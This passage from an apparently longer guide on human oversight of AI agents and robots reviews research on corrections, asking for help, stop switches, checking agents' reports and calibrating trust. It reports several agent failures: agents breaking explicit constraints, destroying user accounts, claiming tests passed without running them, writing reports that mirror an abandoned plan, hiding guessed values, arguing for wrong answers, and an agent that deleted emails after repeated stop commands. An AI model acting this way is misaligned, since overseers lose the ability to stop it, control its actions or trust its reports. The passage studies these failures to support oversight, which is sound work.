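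The robots' training is a more likely cause of their poor response to corrections than the quality of the corrections. Another language model wrote the corrections, and people might write better ones, but the researchers found 44 of the 50 they checked to be accurate. Robot datasets usually attach one sentence to a whole demonstration, so a model learns which task the sentence names but little about how words should alter a movement. When Park and colleagues trained models on descriptions of each segment of a demonstration, the robots moved in the direction the correction specified about 84 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent, where chance is 50. Even then, they didn't consistently complete more tasks.

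This fits the better results in *Yell At Your Robot*, where the lower policy had been trained to respond to corrections. A supervisor shouldn't assume that a robot can use a correction just because it understood the original request. Before relying on corrections, it is worth testing the robot with a few harmless ones, including one in the wrong direction, to see whether its movements change.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, avoided the problem by using a separate language model to interpret the correction, so the robot's own policy doesn't have to. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." The language model converts it into a direction, a rough size and a time window. During that window, software adds a small push in that direction to the policy's actions, and the policy finishes the task by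 itself.

After the researchers moved a real robot's base, it began missing its grasps. One corrective sentence for each failing set of ten trials raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30. The researchers had expected this, because a push can correct a movement that is too short but can't supply a missing plan. Of the instructions that their two models failed on in simulation, only 22 or 23 per cent involved a movement error that a push could correct. More often, the robot had misunderstood the task or picked the wrong object.

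The study also shows why the reach of a correction matters. The gain from applying one correction to every run is:

gain = failure rate × share of failures rescued − success rate × share of successes broken

In a simulated task with a microwave, the robot failed in 9 of 50 runs. When a one-sentence correction was applied to all 50 runs, it fixed 5 of the failures but made 8 of the 41 successful runs fail, so the number of successes fell from 41 to 38. The same correction would have helped if it had been applied only after a failure.

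Kwon and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves, so ordinary users may do less well. They also didn't compare the corrections with a plain retry. An AI model that watched the same videos rescued nothing in up to ten attempts, apparently because it couldn't judge when the robot had missed or by how much. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives a similar reason for keeping people involved. When a depth sensor misreads a distance and the gripper drops an object from too high, a bystander sees the gap at once, while a model looking at the camera images may not.

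### When the system should ask

People wouldn't have to correct some faults if the system asked first. A robot told to "put the bowl in the microwave" may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. But if it asks about everything, its questions become as tiresome as a stream of approval prompts, so it needs a rule for when it is uncertain enough to ask.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. These probabilities are unreliable because the model can give a wrong action a high probability, so the designers first collect *N* example situations for which they know the right action. They score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. They then choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from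 lowest to highest, and take the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as *q*. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

With 99 example situations and an error rate of 10 per cent, the designers need the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else less than 0.1, it keeps two actions and asks which bowl the person means. If it gave the plastic bowl 0.85 and the metal one 0.10, it would keep only the plastic bowl and go ahead without asking.

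If new situations resemble the examples, the kept actions will include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time on average. The method also makes up for an overconfident model. Such a model gives the right action a low probability in many of the examples, which raises *q* and makes the robot ask more often.

The guarantee weakens when the robot moves to a kitchen unlike those in the examples. It also counts all errors equally, whether the robot puts metal in a microwave or picks the wrong colour of plate, so a designer would still want a fixed rule for dangerous cases. And it depends on the person answering correctly, which is more likely for a question about bowls than for one about a database they have never opened.

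### What coding agents get wrong

The broadest evidence on software agents comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including thousands of sessions from *SWE-chat*. A language model looked for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence. This left 16,118 episodes, and human checkers judged about 93 per cent of a sample of these to be genuine.

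The researchers sorted the episodes into seven main categories. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because an episode can belong to several.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when asked to divide a list into pages |
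| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared all ten parts of a task complete just before the feature crashed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in files that it said didn't exist |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran an unsuitable command | 2.9% | Used the syntax of one command line in another |

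Tang and colleagues attributed 74 per cent of the broken constraints, the largest category, to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had plainly received. Naming the constraint is therefore necessary but often not enough, and the supervisor still has to check that the agent kept to it. By contrast, 44 per cent of the misread requests had left out something important, so a question from the agent might have prevented many of these misreadings. However, some developers complained of agents that kept asking for confirmation after being told not to.

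In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the damage was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4 per cent harmed the project in ways that were easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did harm that was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, a developer wanted to add login without passwords, and the agent made a configuration change that destroyed the existing user accounts. The developer complained furiously, but the agent then attempted another change that would have deleted the accounts again. Eventually, instead of reprimanding the agent, the developer told it to stop changing anything and only plan a safe recovery.

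This study doesn't give a success rate for corrections. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.3 per cent of episodes, or 1,504 cases. In 91.5 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 3 per cent. The outcome of the other 90.7 per cent of episodes is unknown, though many of those corrections probably worked, since people who get what they wanted tend to move on without saying so.

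The 91.5 per cent figure also partly reflects how the data were collected. An episode was included only if a developer objected, so errors that the agent fixed before anyone objected would usually be left out. Agents may therefore correct themselves far more often than the 3 per cent recorded. They did so in about a fifth of the resolved episodes involving unsuitable commands, where they often get an error message straight away.

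Problems also tended to recur. Of the sessions that followed one with at least one episode in the same project, 52 per cent had an episode themselves, compared with 34 per cent of those that followed a trouble-free session. Agents may forget corrections between sessions, but differences in difficulty between projects would produce the same pattern even if every correction worked. A supervisor who has corrected the same thing twice should put the rule where the agent will read it at the start of every session.

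The number of episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints or false reports. Agents seem to be improving faster at writing code than at following instructions and reporting accurately on their work. The sessions come from developers who published their logs, and the agents in them are several months old.

### Long conversations and fresh starts

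Corrections also accumulate, so the agent has to combine the original request with everything the user has since added or withdrawn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this by splitting complete instructions with known answers into pieces. In one problem, a boy needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one message at a time.

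Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was about 90 per cent when the model got the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when the same information arrived in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. It occurred even though models given the instruction in pieces could make several attempts and needed only one to be right.

The models' best performances fell only a little, but their results became much less consistent. They tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early, and keep building on it after new information contradicted it. The charity's agent might likewise patch its 1,000 donations instead of exporting them again.

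A model simulated the users, who added information rather than correcting mistakes. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old now. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose a different cause for the problem. They argue that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user intends, and report that a method for correcting this significantly reduces the loss. If they are right, clearer messages should help whichever model the supervisor uses.

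Both explanations are reasons to start again with a full restatement when corrections aren't working. A new conversation contains no wrong attempt for the model to build on, and the user can put everything they have learned into one message. The charity's message would state the goal, the two places where the staff record objections to email, the limit of 1,000 records per request and the rule about not sending. Repeating all this at the end of the old conversation is quicker, and Laban and colleagues found that it recovered part of the loss, but the earlier attempts can still mislead the model.

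Restarting an agent is riskier than restarting a chatbot, because a new conversation doesn't undo the first agent's actions. If the first agent already emailed 200 receipts, a new one that doesn't know this may send them again. The restated instructions therefore need to describe the current state of the work, preferably based on the mail log and the database rather than the first agent's summary. A clearer second attempt is usually worth making after one failed correction, but after two or three, the supervisor is probably spending more time on the conversation than a restart would take.

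### When the supervisor objects

A correction can be wrong, and a good agent would then disagree. The supervisor wants the agent to give way exactly when the agent is mistaken, but models often respond more to the fact that someone objected than to whether the objection is right.

In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues had ten language models answer classification questions, then challenged each answer, right or wrong. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent. A supervisor who tests an agent by asking "are you sure?" therefore learns little if the answer changes, and may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Newer models may well change their answers less often.

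The same thing can happen when the user isn't objecting. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

Models can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer when people try to correct it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to check its answers. When the consultants questioned its output or pointed out errors, the model often responded with more data and arguments for its conclusion. Questioning an agent to check its work can therefore produce a more convincing version of the same mistake. The study describes these exchanges but doesn't establish how often an agent at work would behave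 this way.

The best protection against both responses is evidence from outside the conversation. When another developer in Tang and colleagues' study reported errors in certain files, the agent insisted that those files weren't in the project and blamed old settings. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors in the same files, which settled the matter better than a longer argument would have. The manager could similarly answer a confident defence of the 1,000 donations with the total from the bank.

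Neutral wording probably helps as well. A manager who says "Show me the database's own count" is asking for something they can check, and isn't telling the agent which answer they expect. If the agent changes its answer, the supervisor should ask what new fact led to the change and not accept an apology in its place.

### Why "stop" needs its own switch

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on, Hindustan Times reported in *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

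The coverage rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and nobody seems to have examined the system independently. Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of room condenses the earlier conversation into a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably never triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

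Compaction may explain why the agent started but doesn't clearly explain why it didn't stop. The Indian Express reports in *When AI agents misfire* that the agent lost the command to stop during compaction, but Yue said that it lost her original instruction. Her later messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have read them and continued.

A message telling an agent to stop may not work, because the model processes it as more text. The software has to deliver the message between two actions, and the model has to give it more weight than the unfinished task and then take no further action. The command can fail at any of these steps, and the supervisor is most likely to need it when the agent is already misinterpreting text. The spoken "stop" in *Yell At Your Robot* likewise depends on a microphone and on software recognising the word, so it is suitable for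 interrupting a clumsy grasp but not for protecting someone's hand.

A proper stop works whether or not the model complies. It can end the agent's processes, as Yue did, or withdraw the agent's access to the account. On a robot, it can cut power to the motors, provided the arm won't then drop what it is holding. Ending the processes doesn't stop copies of the agent running elsewhere, but withdrawing access keeps them out of the account too. Neither method cancels requests that a mail server has already accepted, such as one to delete 500 messages.

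The supervisor also has to be able to reach the switch. Yue could watch the agent and message it from her phone, but could stop it only at her desk. Anyone who plans to supervise from a phone should first test stopping the agent from the phone during a harmless task, and count how many more actions the agent takes before it stops.

After the deletion, the agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before any bulk operation. The file may survive compaction better than an instruction in the conversation, but the model still has to read and obey the rule. Yue had wanted suggestions, and the agent needed only permission to read her mail to make them. If it had not been able to delete anything, the worst it could have done after forgetting her instruction was suggest the wrong emails.

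## Checking the finished work

The charity's agent exports the donations again, emails the receipts and writes, "All done. I sent receipts to every eligible donor and confirmed that the totals match." The manager now has to decide whether to believe it. The manager can't recall the emails, but can still send a donor a corrected receipt if they find the error before the donor files a tax return.

People often miss errors when they check an agent's finished work. In two experiments from 2026, participants who could inspect everything the agent had produced still accepted nearly half of its wrong answers and about 60 per cent of its faulty programs.

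### What the closing report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of their actions in 5,851 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions.

Reports can reasonably be brief, since one that covered every action would be as long as the log. Brevity is also a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

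About a third of the agents' claims stated an outcome, such as "All tests pass", which is usually what the supervisor most wants to know. In one session where the agent claimed this, it had searched through the test files but never run a test. In another session, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the server, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took 99 claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle and checked them against the logs by hand. They found support for only 36, but because of how the sample was chosen, this isn't an error rate for reports in general.

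When an agent kept to its plan, its report followed what it did, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing. But if the pattern is real, a supervisor who approved the plan could mistake such a report for confirmation that everything went as agreed.

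### The aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, a written trace of its actions and a series of screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran several tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium in a year by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

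Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

The calculation shows why the estimate is hard to see:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket for the five-year-old + ticket for the two-year-old) − cost of the passes

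As a made-up example, suppose an adult's ticket costs $40, the two-year-old gets in free and the passes cost $300. If the agent guesses that the five-year-old's ticket costs $30, it calculates a saving of $140, but if the ticket really costs $20, the saving is only $100. The formula suits the question, the arithmetic is correct and $140 is a believable saving, so a supervisor who checks the sum will find nothing wrong unless they also ask where the $30 came from.

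The agent made other assumptions. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

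The agent consistently assumed that the family were not residents when it used the aquarium's website, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, but consistently assumed that they were residents when it used the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which lists all its prices on one page. Its assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout, when it should have asked the family.

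Some participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another, in a separate food-ordering task, believed the log when it listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

### Three ways to display a run

The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display gave a short written justification, with phrases linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, and then the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one. The full trace was always available.

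| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, much as people trust a plan because it is neatly organised. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because a box labelled "find the child's ticket price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. A list of the agent's assumptions can include the guess. Participants praised these lists, and some used them to find errors.

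The comparison can't establish that the specification display was best. Each display had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. With only two wrong answers per display, one hard task could account for the gap. The marking was also uneven. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

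Diagrams can help people check other kinds of material. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in AI solutions to school mathematics problems. Those who saw the solutions as interactive graphs detected 85.6 per cent of errors, compared with 73.5 per cent for those who read ordinary text, and were slightly faster. But a graph of a mathematics problem can show every number needed to redo the calculation, while a flowchart of a web search can't show a page the agent never opened. Nine in ten solutions in the study's collection also contained a planted error, which gave people good reason to keep looking.

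*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports an even larger gain from a trace that groups actions into stages and marks failed ones in red. Twenty people answered questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. With this trace, they got 95 per cent right in an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76 per cent in 100 seconds with the ordinary log. A display like this should help a supervisor who already suspects a problem. But it would not have marked the guessed ticket price in red, because guessing a price doesn't produce an error message.

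### A faster check that caught no more errors

The interface in the third study combined the specification display with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the lines and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

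Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 per cent with the ordinary trace (35 of 48 judgements correct) to 77 per cent with the new interface (37 of 48). People correctly identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, the largest change in confidence the researchers found.

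The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with either display, and that they wrongly rejected two sound answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. Those two rejections account for the new interface's two extra correct judgements. So the interface seems to have made people more willing to accept answers without making them better at finding errors.

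These results are all tentative because the study had only 12 participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The interval for the time saved on errors includes zero. The interval for confidence in accepted errors barely excludes zero and is based on 11 judgements with each display. The study found no sign that the interface helped people catch errors, but it was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

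The green ticks in the interface may explain part of the extra confidence. The researchers made the displays by hand from the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, that requirement still got a tick. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them.

Completeness was particularly hard to judge. One question was which members of Apple's board had not held senior executive positions at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three. The supervisor could not find the two missing names by checking everything the agent wrote about that person, and would have to start from the full list of directors.

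### Thirty-six programmers and a fault that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's functions was correct, one had a visible fault and failed the supplied tests, and one had a silent fault but passed them. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic behaviour.

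The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check it, such as running the code, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is finding and fixing the fault.

The table follows the 71 cases of a silent fault for which the researchers had a usable outcome.

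| Stage reached | All 71 cases | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired it after these stages | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Repaired it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

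Nearly everybody did some extra checking, but much of it was generic. People reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Only 40 of the 65 cases with extra checks (62 per cent) included one relevant to the requirements. At every other stage, 86 to 92 per cent of cases went on to the next. If relevant checks had been as common as success at the later stages, and the success rates at those stages had stayed the same, people would have repaired about half of the faults this way instead of 37 per cent.

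People didn't always fix a fault, even when they had good evidence of it. In five cases, the output in front of them exposed the fault, but they didn't recognise what it meant. In four more, they recognised the fault but failed to repair it.

### The missing refund

One function had to add up each member's bill from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The silent fault made the program treat a refund like a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it.

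The amounts below are invented, but the fault is the one from the study.

| Test | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $15 | $25 | $40 |

The first two tests give the same result whether or not the fault is present, so passing them is no evidence about refunds. Rerunning the supplied case adds no evidence either, because the faulty program has already passed it. Testing a cancelled charge is a more thoughtful choice, because cancellations are in the requirements, but it checks a part of the program that works.

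A charge with an equal refund exposes the fault at once, and the result is easy to interpret because a member who got all their money back should owe nothing. But a program that wrongly wiped the whole bill of any member with a refund would also give zero, and would pass. The partial refund in the last row would catch both faults.

Nine of the 12 people who encountered the refund fault in the billing task repaired it. In another task, the program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one that ended at 10:00 and one that began at 10:00. Only one of 12 people repaired that fault. To find it, they had to think of testing back-to-back classes. More people may have thought to test refunds because the requirements for the bill mentioned them by name.

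### Feeling sure

People failed to repair a silent fault in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79 per cent) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. Confidence was also highest in the billing task, but it varied far less between tasks than the repair rate did.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people repaired one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing people with their own usual standard. Someone who always claims to be thorough isn't necessarily more careful than someone who doesn't, but a supervisor who says they checked less than usual is probably right.

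People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that difference must be the time spent on the repair itself, so the gap doesn't prove that five more minutes of checking would have found the fault. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate who was checking well.

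Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners repaired 17 per cent of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

The repair rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. People were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Before the second round, they saw which of their first three solutions were wrong, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Feedback may well have improved their checking, but practice may have too, and nobody repeated the tasks without feedback for comparison.

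A visible failure seemed to help people repair later silent faults, but only briefly. When a silent fault came straight after a visible failure, people repaired 12 of 24 (50 per cent). When a correctly completed task came in between, they repaired 1 of 11 (9 per cent). This fits the idea that a single success makes people relax, but the second figure comes from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but they still treat it as suggestive. Across all task orders, people repaired about 40 per cent of silent faults whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

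### Choosing evidence that could show a fault

The two experiments suggest a way to check finished work. The supervisor lists what could be wrong, chooses evidence that would look different if those problems existed, and interprets that evidence without relying on the agent's account. Neither experiment tested this as a procedure, but each step addresses a point where participants went wrong.

The supervisor's list of possible faults should start from the request. The agent may have missed any of the request's conditions, or guessed wrong about something the request left open, such as whether the family lived in Washington. The supervisor can also ask the agent to list its assumptions, but shouldn't treat that list as complete. It also helps to ask what the agent might have left out, because a missing name or donor is hard to notice by reading only what is on the page.

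For each possible fault, the supervisor then asks whether the fault would change the result of a check. If it wouldn't, the check is useless for that fault, however reassuring it feels. The table shows this test applied to the charity's receipts.

| Possible fault | A check that would miss it | A check that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The export stopped early | Adding up the exported donations again | Comparing the number exported with the database's own count |
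| Donors who had objected got an email | Reading a few receipts for mistakes | Finding the objections in the donors' notes and looking for those names in the mail log |
| One donor had two records | Checking the sum on each receipt | Looking for two receipts with the same postal address |
| The agent used the wrong year | Checking that every date falls within the agent's range | Comparing that range with the tax year |

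Looking through a random sample is no substitute for the list if the fault is rare. The chance that a sample of *n* items contains at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − share of items that are faulty)ⁿ

If 3 of 1,200 receipts went to people who had objected, a random sample of 10 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 100 raises the chance to about 22 per cent. Even if the sample includes one, the receipt would look normal, because the mistake was sending it.

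The source of the sample also matters, because a sample of receipts can never include a donor who didn't get one. The manager could instead pick ten donations at random from the charity's database and look for each one in the agent's exported file. If the export had missed 400 of the 1,400 donations, the chance of finding all ten would be about 3.5 per cent, so this small check would very probably reveal the problem.

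Finally, the supervisor has to interpret the result. Writing down the expected answer before looking is an easy precaution. Someone who has written "$0" next to the refund test is less likely to glance at "$40" and move on. The expected answer should come from a source other than the agent, such as the requirements, the bank statement or the aquarium's price page.

Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* delegated this part too, asking the agent to handle unusual cases or write the tests and then running whatever it wrote. That can save time, but an agent that ignores refunds may write a test that expects $40, and noticing that the test is wrong is also difficult. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which state what should be true when a program runs. The programmers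 judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. Reading a test's expected results is therefore worthwhile only if the supervisor works out a few by hand.

These checks are not worth doing for every job. If the agent has tidied a backed-up folder, a quick look is enough. The supervisor can also check for the most harmful faults first and stop when the next check would take more effort than it is likely to save.

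### Reports that are easier to check

Much of the supervisor's work would be easier if the closing report and the trace were designed for checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. A claim that the agent edited a file can link to the edit, while a claim that all tests pass should link to the test run, and the interface could flag the claim if the log contains no such run. They also recommend showing which planned steps have no matching action and which actions were never in the plan, so that the report can't obscure where the agent departed from the plan.

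A link only shows that an action took place. If the agent's tests never included a refund, "All tests pass" would link to a real test run and still be misleading. The agent's report should therefore also state what the tests covered and, ideally, what they left out.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people wanted an overview from which they could move quickly to the details. Showing every step overwhelmed them, while a summary of the process hid errors in individual steps. Similarly, the eight experienced users who tried the trace in *From Watching to Steering* looked for the part that answered a particular question instead of reading from beginning to end. These findings support keeping the full trace and making it easy to search, with a short report at the top that helps the supervisor decide where to look.

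The report also needs to include what the agent didn't find or do. In the third aquarium researchers' interface, a yellow question mark showed that the agent had found too little information about a requirement, and a red cross showed that the evidence contradicted it. *Atlas* (2026) displays the options that an agent put off or ruled out, with the recorded reason for each. In 28 research runs averaging about 84 minutes, agents put off about 22 options per run and ruled out about 6. Few people will want to review about 28 decisions after every job, so the display needs to show first the ones that could change the answer.

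For the charity, "All done" could become:

- Sent 1,180 receipts. Left out 20 donors: 12 had unsubscribed and 8 had notes asking for no email.
- Exported 1,400 donations, the same number as the database's count. Did not compare the total with the bank statement.
- Assumed that the tax year runs from January to December.
- Did not check whether any donor has two records.

This takes perhaps half a minute to read, and the last three lines give the manager specific things to check. The agent could still have made up any of the numbers, so ordinary software should fill in the counts from the database and the mail log. Ticks beside requirements can be just as unreliable, and a question mark is more accurate when the only evidence is the agent's own statement.

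## Matching trust to the system's reliability

After a month of using the agent, the charity's manager has to decide how much of its future work to check. Checking everything would take longer than doing the work by hand, so the decision depends on how much the manager trusts the agent and whether the agent deserves that trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* found that involving people in the plan did not calibrate their trust, and the other remedies researchers have tried only partly work.

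### Trust, confidence and reliance

Much of the research on this subject builds on *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that a system will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending the agent's receipts without opening them. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence that they could do the job themselves. A manager who doubts the agent may still send its receipts unchecked an hour before a deadline.

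Lee and See also wrote that people base their trust in a system on what it has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A new language agent has a short record, and users know how it works mainly from its own description. They can therefore easily base their trust on how well the agent writes instead of on better evidence.

Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate how much they trust a system, confidence by asking how likely a particular output is to be right, and reliance by recording which outputs people accept. These measures can give different results. When Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, changed how people received an AI's suggestions, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed on one measure fell from 64 to 48 per cent. Their average trust rating fell only from 3.91 to 3.72 out of 5, a difference that could be due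 to chance. A company that only surveyed its users about trust would have missed the improvement.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest test of reliance is to compare the supervisor's detection rate with their false-alarm rate. A supervisor who accepts 80 per cent of right outputs and 80 per cent of wrong ones isn't telling them apart, even if the system is right 80 per cent of the time.

For confidence, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used two measures. To calculate the *calibration error*, they sorted judgements into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with how often the answers in it were right:

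calibration error = Σ share of judgements in the group × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|

The sum runs over all groups, and the vertical bars mean the direction of the error doesn't matter. If people are 90 per cent sure of a group of answers and 70 per cent of those are right, the error for that group is 20 percentage points.

The other measure is *discrimination*, the chance that someone is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

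A hypothetical month at the charity shows why the calibration error isn't enough. The manager thinks the agent is right about 80 per cent of the time, whatever the task.

| Task | Results | Share that were right | Manager's confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up donations | 100 | 99% | 80% | 19 points too low |
| Finding duplicate records | 50 | 70% | 80% | 10 points too high |
| Finding objections to email in the notes | 50 | 52% | 80% | 28 points too high |
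| All tasks | 200 | 80% | 80% | None |

The manager's average is exactly right, and the calibration error is zero because all 200 judgements fall into a single group. But the manager is wrong about every task, by 19 points on average. This problem would show up in the discrimination score, which would be 0.5 because the manager is equally confident in every task.

The mistake can lead the manager to find fewer errors. Suppose the manager has time for 40 checks and always recognises an error when checking. Spreading the checks evenly over the 200 results would find about 8 of the 40 errors, while using all 40 checks on the notes would find about 19.

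### What well-written answers do to confidence

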